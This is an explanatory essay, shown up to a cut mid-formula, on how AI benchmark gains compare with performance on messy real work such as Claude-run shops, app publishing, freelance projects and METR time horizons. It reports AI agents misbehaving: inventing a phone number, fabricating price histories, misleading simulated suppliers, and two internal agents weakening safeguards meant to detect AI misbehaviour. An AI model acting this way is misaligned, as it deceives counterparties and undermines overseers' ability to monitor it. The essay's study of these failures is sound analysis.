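A maintainer can review a small code change in minutes, but finding out whether a research proposal was worth pursuing can take months, and even then nobody knows what the rejected alternative would have produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose well between proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key.

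Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

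To get a usable answer key, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the key on 77% of them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answer key 60% of the time. Every other model's score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on ordinary agent benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

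Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could in principle disagree with the researchers and be right, especially since the researchers had only about six minutes per proposal for their first scores. But the models' disagreements don't look considered, because swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from a specific bias that developers could correct.

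AI agents look far more capable when they can measure whether a research idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to mitigate ten faults that public benchmarks already measure in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and kept what improved the safety scores without much loss of general ability.

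The agents found fixes for all ten. On deception, their methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers' ideas, according to Anthropic. If a model started at 60%, closing 85% of the gap would bring it to 94%. The best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison favors the agents because it sets their best ideas, found through repeated testing, against the average human idea. Still, success on new tests is good evidence that the agents had not merely learned to exploit the original benchmarks.

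The contrast with TASTE is easy to overstate, because judging someone else's proposal is a different task from developing one's own. But the two results are consistent if agents can test ideas instead of judging them in advance. If only 5% of an agent's ideas work, testing a hundred of them gives it a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that does. Anthropic reports that in an earlier experiment on a single measurable problem, nine agents closed 97% of the gap to the best result they could expect, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. If each test had taken a year, they would have had to choose their ideas much more carefully.

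This distinction matters for AI safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that people who automate safety research will eventually need an overall estimate of whether the next system is safe. No benchmark supplies that estimate, because somebody has to judge whether the measured faults are the ones that matter and whether the separate results together support the conclusion. The paper argues that such an estimate could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

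### Substitutes for a grader

One response is to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or model can apply to each piece of work. Most models did better on TASTE with the researchers' rubric, or with examples of the researchers' past preferences, than with neither. But models given the rubric still gave the original question too much weight, despite the rubric's instruction to disregard it. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

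A rubric also has to include everything that matters. Someone could add "has clear documentation" to the grading of code, and developers could then train models on it. But that criterion would cover only one kind of fault, and METR's reviewers found at least three kinds in each of the 15 changes they examined. A new project may also have conventions that nobody thought to list.

Language models can also act as judges, so grading needs less human labor. They seem to do this best when they can investigate. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI let agents read the code, run the tests and study failed attempts, with a researcher making the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The engineers considered overly lax tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

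That weakness matters because developers might use such a judge for training. An overly strict judge wastes good attempts, but an overly lax one rewards bad attempts, which trains the model to produce more of them. The better a model becomes at finding answers that the judge accepts, the more the judge's mistakes matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it matches what we would expect from training with a lax judge.

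Researchers can also treat a decision people have already made as the right answer. *CodeTaste* does this with refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Agents performed well when given a detailed description of the change, but when told only which area of the code to work on, they often failed to find the change the human developers had chosen. Having agents propose a plan first brought their changes closer to the developers'. But there are usually several sensible ways to reorganize a program, and a grader based on one team's decision will mark the others as wrong.

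In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models had to choose between two options at decision points in long research and engineering projects. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%. This is a much better result than the similar top score on TASTE, because a model got credit only if it chose correctly with the options in both orders, so random guessing would earn 25% rather than the 50% it would earn on TASTE. GPT-5.6 Sol was near chance on TASTE, but it seems to have some judgment about how to continue a project, even without a program to check each choice.

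A slower method is to compare models' research proposals with what researchers later publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals across four fields, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The models often picked the same topics and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach.

Later publications are an imperfect answer key, since researchers follow fashions and a good idea may go unused for years. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this with a blind review, in which experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success and closest to them on presentation. Proposals with ideas that appeared in no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than missed opportunities. However, the experts were again only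 predicting whether the proposals would succeed.

Delayed outcomes are even harder to use for training. A developer who waits a year for each set of results gets only ten rounds of training in a decade, and by then the model that made the first proposals is obsolete. Past decisions with known outcomes can provide faster practice, an approach the 2026 papers use, but only until those outcomes appear in the models' training data.

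### When slow feedback becomes no feedback

Most of these difficulties are a matter of degree. A test suite takes minutes, a maintainer's review costs more, and a drug trial takes years, but all three eventually provide some information about whether the work was good. Developers can buy more reviews, build better simulations, or train models to predict slow results from quick measurements.

Combining the opinions of several judges can reduce noise. If 25 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 85% of the time. This calculation fails if the judges share a bias. Twenty-five copies of a model that tends to pick whichever proposal comes first will mostly make the same mistake, and 25 researchers with the same training may do so too.

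Some questions cannot be settled by waiting for a result, such as whose interests the freeway in Rittel and Webber's example should serve. A developer can train a model to predict each group's verdict or the result of a vote, but first has to decide which of these to reward. Such problems therefore differ in kind from benchmark tasks, whose scoring rule is already fixed, though human planners face the same choice.

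For the far larger set of problems where good work exists but takes a lot of effort to recognize, the limits of present methods depend on how well skills transfer from graded to ungraded work. The evidence conflicts. Newer models wrote code that maintainers liked better, although tests don't reward style. Yet models that excel at programming and mathematics choose between research proposals only about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap with human researchers, and Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on each decision. Present methods might therefore be enough, but there would be good reason to doubt it if scores on tests like TASTE stayed near chance while scores on checkable work kept rising.

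## Trials in live settings and real jobs

Researchers can also judge work that has no automatic grader by giving an AI system a real job and reading through what it did. Kapoor and colleagues call these trials open-world evaluations and recommend them as a complement to benchmarks. Most involve live users or services. Other evidence comes from paid work, where a client or employer decides whether the result is good enough.

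### An app in the App Store

In their first trial, CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the work around the programming, such as obtaining security certificates, posting a privacy policy, filling in compliance forms and passing Apple's review. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the OpenClaw harness, had its own Mac and its own email and developer accounts.

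In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to intervene five times. Four were due to Apple's rules, which reserve some steps for a human, or to a crash in the harness, which the researchers chose not to count against the agent. The fifth was avoidable. The agent lost track of login details it had been given, asked for help, then got in with a key stored elsewhere on the computer.

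The trial cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app. The rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

The logs also show that the agent filled in the phone number on Apple's form with one reserved for use in fiction instead of asking for a real one. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors, but Apple approved it. An automatic grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed all three faults.

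One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do so reliably. The researchers had also spent about eight hours on setup and fixed several problems during two dry runs. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection, which might have required the most judgment from a human developer. Kapoor and colleagues planned further trials in AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks.

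### A shop run by Claude

Unlike publishing an app, which ends with Apple's approval, running a business has no end point. In March 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers on the office messaging system, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work.

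The shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes that employees had requested, partly as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, the agent announced it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days. It also told some customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

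In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Engineers had also given the agent customer records, better stock information and a rule that it must look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic thought that making it follow procedures like this had helped a great deal. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful, since it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

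People could still easily talk the shop's agents into bad ideas. The agents were willing to sign a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After reports of theft, an agent offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

These customers were mostly colleagues having fun. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another of the machines went to The Wall Street Journal, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt. Andon Labs later opened a full-sized store in San Francisco with an AI system in charge. According to the same post, a visitor in September 2026 found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and the store was losing money fast.

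Similar work looks much easier in simulation. In the same month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on a test in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. On average, GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515, GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

The contrast with the San Francisco store is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison. New shops run by people often lose money too, and a store has costs that a vending machine doesn't. Measuring how much of the difference comes from what the simulation leaves out would require running the same business in simulation and in real life, preferably with a human manager for comparison.

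### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers many more jobs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, published it in October 2025. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent got the client's brief and files, and it succeeded if human reviewers judged that a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

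The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, reached 3.75%, three more projects than Manus. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a baseline and not an estimate of what agents can do in December 2026.

Reviewers judged about 46% of the failures they examined to be poor in quality and about 36% to be incomplete, such as a video that was far too short. About 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between drawings. Some failures had more than one fault. Agents did best on projects that mainly involved sound, images, writing or simple web programming.

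A score of 2.5% doesn't prove that real work is different in kind. The study excluded work that required talking to the client, and every project came with a brief and the necessary files, so in that respect the projects were better prepared than many real requests. They were hard largely because they were long, used unusual file formats and required everything to be right. If a project has 20 independent parts and an agent does each one acceptably 90% of the time, the whole project will be acceptable only 12% of the time. At 98% for each part, the figure for the whole project would be 67%. An agent can therefore have considerable ability and still score very low, and its score can rise quickly as it improves on each part.

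### Experienced developers with and without AI

Many people use AI as an assistant instead of giving it a whole project. METR tested this kind of use in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

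Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still thought it had made them about 20% faster. They were wrong about the direction of the effect, so reports that AI has sped people up need independent support.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and that new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group took.

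Becker and colleagues consider these data unreliable and think they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and declined to take part. The choice of tasks can also hide a benefit. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, but the developer keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will measure no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

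A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, METR gave all participants eight working hours to speed up the same program for training a model, and randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more. But a computer can measure how fast a program runs, so the pilot provides less evidence about work that is hard to grade.

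AI can also save a lot of time without adding much value. For example, a developer might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may be worth very little. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people who use AI at work.

### OpenAI's own research

The largest body of evidence about current systems comes from the companies that make them. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The tasks came from the researchers' ordinary work and had not been prepared for a benchmark.

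Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of these coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the work to four tenths, the overall success rate will rise from about 31% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. If researchers instead became more ambitious and delegated harder tasks, the overall rate could understate the agents' improvement.

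The grading method adds more uncertainty. For a similar analysis in September, OpenAI had an AI system decide whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The omitted tasks were probably harder to judge, so the published rate may describe the work that is easier to check. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). The trade was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Still, OpenAI also published the same staff's criticisms of the agents' research judgment and their complaints about "AI slop".

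AI companies have an interest in how these results look, and outsiders can check only part of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but some of the underlying ratings came from Claude itself. METR examined confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but its researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore have an independent opinion but can't examine the main reasons for it.

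### Which failures newer models reduced

Missing context was probably one reason AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial. They had worked on their projects for about five years on average and knew many things that nobody had written down. Newer models seem to have reduced this problem, at least where an agent can look up what it needs. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An agent that can read the company's code and error messages has most of the context it needs to fix a broken experiment, but it has much less context when only a colleague remembers the reason for a decision.

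The lost login details in the CRUX trial were a different problem, because the agent had received them and then lost track of them. Better notes might prevent this without any change to the model.

Poor perception contributed to the weak results on freelance projects, many of which required an agent to notice that a drawing or video looked wrong. It may also explain the badly formatted screenshot in the App Store. In the trials Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, agents could work on text for 10 to 100 times longer than they could operate a computer by sight.

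AI models have made some progress with physical equipment. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees who were not roboticists to program a four-legged robot, and the team that could use Claude did much better than the team that couldn't. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything the human teams had completed, without help and about 20 times faster than the fastest team. But connecting to a robot is mostly a software problem, so success at that step doesn't show that Opus 4.7 sees much better than Opus 4.1. Ilie and colleagues wrote that language models are far from having solved robotics.

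It is harder to tell whether judgment has improved. The shop in Anthropic's office made fewer bad sales in its second phase, but the new procedures would probably have helped the old model too. At OpenAI, high-level planning still accounted for a tiny share of what agents wrote in August 2026. The researchers interviewed for the November report said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's programming agent had helped produce key insights about training for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. This evidence is limited and comes from inside one company, but it counts against the view that agents can contribute only routine work.

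Some failures depend on how other people behave. The Wall Street Journal's reporters kept trying arguments on the agent running the vending machine until some worked, so it faced much harder cases than ordinary customers would have given it. A newer model may resist those arguments and still be persuaded by new ones. Repeating the trial with the same reporters and a late-2026 model would be a good test, but nobody has published one.

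People can also limit what AI achieves without trying to trick it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that had adopted AI programming tools with those that had not yet, in a sample of 718. The tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the companies' software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

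AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose a new feature takes 60 hours to write, 20 to review and 20 for everything else. If AI makes the writing three times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 60. If the code is also harder to review, so that reviewing takes 30 hours, the total is 70, and the company gets its feature about 1.4 times faster. Better models could reduce the reviewing by producing cleaner code, and AI could do some of it. But if companies respond by producing many more changes, human reviewers may be as busy as before.

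Of the failures in these trials, dishonest shortcuts show the least sign of improvement. The agent that invented a phone number in the CRUX trial knew the researchers were counting avoidable requests for help, which they think may have discouraged it from asking. Newer models did worse things in Andon Labs' simulated business. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they had sent an order twice. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal programming agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behavior by AI.

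The suppliers were simulated, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game. But they were instructed to make as much money as possible. Grading by profit is automatic, like grading with a test suite, and has the same weakness of not rewarding honesty. Greater ability alone is unlikely to solve this, since a more capable agent can also invent a more convincing price history. Developers would have to train models directly for honesty or monitor them closely enough to catch the lies.

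## How the gap changes over time and what that implies for forecasts

Newer models have reduced several of the failures seen in live trials, but a handful of trials can't show how fast the gap between benchmark tasks and real problems is changing. If AI is improving equally fast at both, forecasters can estimate how long after succeeding at benchmark tasks it will handle real problems. If it is improving more slowly at real problems, benchmark scores become a worse guide every year. METR has collected the most data on this, using a measure it calls the time horizon.

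### From test results to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it in four steps.

1. They chose 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out a shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours.
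2. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours.
3. They ran each agent about eight times on each task, and a program graded the results.
4. For each agent, they fitted a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

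p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. The agent therefore has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, which makes h its time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, it averages roughly 0.6 for these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

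With that β, a model whose horizon is two hours has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon, which agrees with the measured 80% horizons. On the same curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR can't check that figure, because it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no errors in the tasks.

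The time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than a person would. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A user who learns which tasks the model can do reliably can get far more out of it than the 50% figure suggests.

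The human times come from people who were new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few bugs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The models failed at it in about 30 attempts. On these bugs, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio holds elsewhere, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about two to eight hours of work for an experienced colleague.

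### Where the measurements stand

The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in April 2025, which had one of 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affected this result, because the new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the one for an early version of GPT-4 by 57%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

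Later models failed so few of the tasks that their time horizons became hard to estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small statistical choices also have a larger effect near the limit. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

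METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on November 20, presents new measurements that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

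The update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in late 2026, but to learn whether it is growing, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

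Equal increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to early 2025 may have come from models crossing this range. That can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

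### Sixteen ways a task can be messy

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, and Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much that matters. Two contractors and a researcher checked the tasks lasting a minute or longer for 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for AI. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

| Group | Features that each add one point |
|---|---|
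| Origin | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; an unusual constraint makes it harder |
| Goal and grading | Grading is not purely automatic; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result has to serve an unstated purpose; the agent has no ready way to check its answer |
| Cost of mistakes | A limited resource can run out; the agent can't easily return to the starting point; a weak performer could easily do permanent damage early on |
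| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; opponents exploit weaknesses; several processes or agents need coordination in real time |
| What the agent must find or make | Information it could not already know; new tools or changes to itself; a lasting improvement in its own general ability |

Several of these are milder versions of features that Rittel and Webber discussed, such as the lack of a second attempt. But none covers a goal that people have not agreed on. Even the item about hidden scoring rules applies only when somebody has decided what the rules are.

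The average task had a messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points (b = −0.081), so if a task's length implied a 60% chance of success, four extra features would lower it to about 28%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251).

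Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on the messier half was much slower or had leveled off.

This is the best direct evidence that the gap is stable, but it compares tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones. The measured slope can't continue to the messiness of a research paper. At that slope, raising the messiness score from 3.2 to 12 would lower the success rate by 71 percentage points, which would make the predicted rate negative for many tasks. The relationship must therefore change somewhere, and no task in the study is messy enough to show where. Success might level off at a low but useful rate or drop to nearly zero.

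Some features also hardly varied across tasks. A program scored every task, and none involved working with or against other autonomous agents. The study therefore provides very little evidence about work without an automatic grader, even though grading is one of the listed features.

Equal gains in percentage points can also reflect unequal growth in time horizons. On METR's curve with a β of 0.6, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes about 3.7 doublings of the horizon, while raising it from 30% to 70% takes only 2.8. The messier half of the tasks started at a lower success rate, so its horizon may have grown faster than the other half's.

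Finally, people may misjudge what makes a task messy for an AI. In one task, the solver had to search a set of files for a fact from "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and telling the solver only that the answer was in one of them. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the exact words "AR report", failed to find the file because it was called "ARA report", and guessed.

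### Work outside software

METR compared time horizons across domains using nine existing benchmarks and some data on driving. In early 2025, time horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate.

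That looks like a constant gap. Part of the cause was inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. However, a horizon 50 times shorter than 100 minutes is two minutes, where Fithian's flat stretch begins. If computer use has a similar stretch, its horizon might have grown quickly and then slowed. Fithian studied only METR's software tasks, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

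Driving was improving much more slowly. METR estimated that Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled its performance about every 20 months, using a different method because the data were different. Driving was also the only domain in the comparison not based on a benchmark. One example doesn't show that AI always improves more slowly at real work, especially since driving differs from software in many other ways, including the physical hardware and the low tolerance for errors.

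METR wrote that it didn't know whether the gap between benchmarks and real tasks is a constant factor or a difference in growth rate. It also warned that people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would leave the areas where AI is stuck out of the data. The measure also doesn't suit every kind of work. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price had no significant relationship with whether a model could do it.

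### Tests of teamwork

Real work usually involves other people, but METR's tasks did not. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models in small teams in which one member is scripted to cause a problem. In one task, a colleague wants to switch off a test so the product can ship on time. A program checks the final result, and the score counts only tasks that the model can do alone.

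Wu and colleagues built 94 of their 240 tasks from real records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and 146 from existing benchmarks. Models that did well on one kind also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.99. The reported interval, 0.95 to 0.98, oddly excludes that value, but all of these figures are very high. The benchmark-based tasks were harder by an average of 10.7 percentage points.

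All 240 tasks have fixed scripts and automatic graders, so this result doesn't prove that real problems are no different from benchmark tasks. The comparison concerns where the material came from, and SWE-bench also started from real bugs. The result does show that basing a task on a real event doesn't make it messy or hard, so benchmark designers who want realism have to preserve more of the event than its subject.

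In another experiment in the same study, Wu and colleagues tested whether models would notice that a colleague needed help without anyone pointing it out. They ran these tasks on quiet days and on busy ones, when the model had its own work and routine messages kept arriving. Three leading models acted on the need in 92% of runs on quiet days, but in only 72% on busy ones. The models and tasks were the same, but the busy days gave the models more to ignore, which is a difference in degree.

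More capable models weren't better at every part of teamwork. In the conflict tasks, a teammate pushes for a worse deal and threatens to walk away. Flagship models fully passed 14% of these tests, compared with 53% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which ranked near the bottom overall. But the deals that the flagship models accepted still kept 95% of the best possible joint value. Whether accepting them was a failure depends on how much a team should value agreement, and the scoring rule assumes an answer by rewarding firmness.

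### A delay, a widening gap or a ceiling

The evidence leaves three main possibilities for how AI's performance on messy tasks will develop. To compare them, suppose that the time horizon for tidy tasks is 40 hours and doubles every four months, and that the horizon for messy tasks is 50 times shorter, or 48 minutes. The factor of 50 comes from the comparison with computer use, since nobody has measured the gap for messy work in general.

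| Years from the start | Tidy tasks | Messy tasks, constant gap | Messy tasks, half the growth rate | Messy tasks, ceiling at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1 | 320 hours | 6.4 hours | 2.3 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 2 | 2,560 hours | 51 hours | 6.4 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 20,480 hours | 410 hours | 18 hours | 8 hours |

If the gap is constant, it amounts to a delay. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, which take 39 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, 23 months if it doubles every four, and 20 months at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The gap between contractors and experienced maintainers is a factor of 5 to 18, which is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about 8 to 15 months at the latest rate.

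This possibility is compatible with the structural reading of "in kind", which says that real problems have a feature benchmark tasks lack. That feature would make problems harder by a fixed factor, and models would overcome it after a few more years of progress at the same rate. The methodological and empirical readings would both be false.

If messy tasks double half as fast, the ratio between the two horizons grows without limit. With a doubling time of d for tidy tasks and 2d for messy ones, a gap that starts at 50 becomes

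50 × 2^(t/2d)

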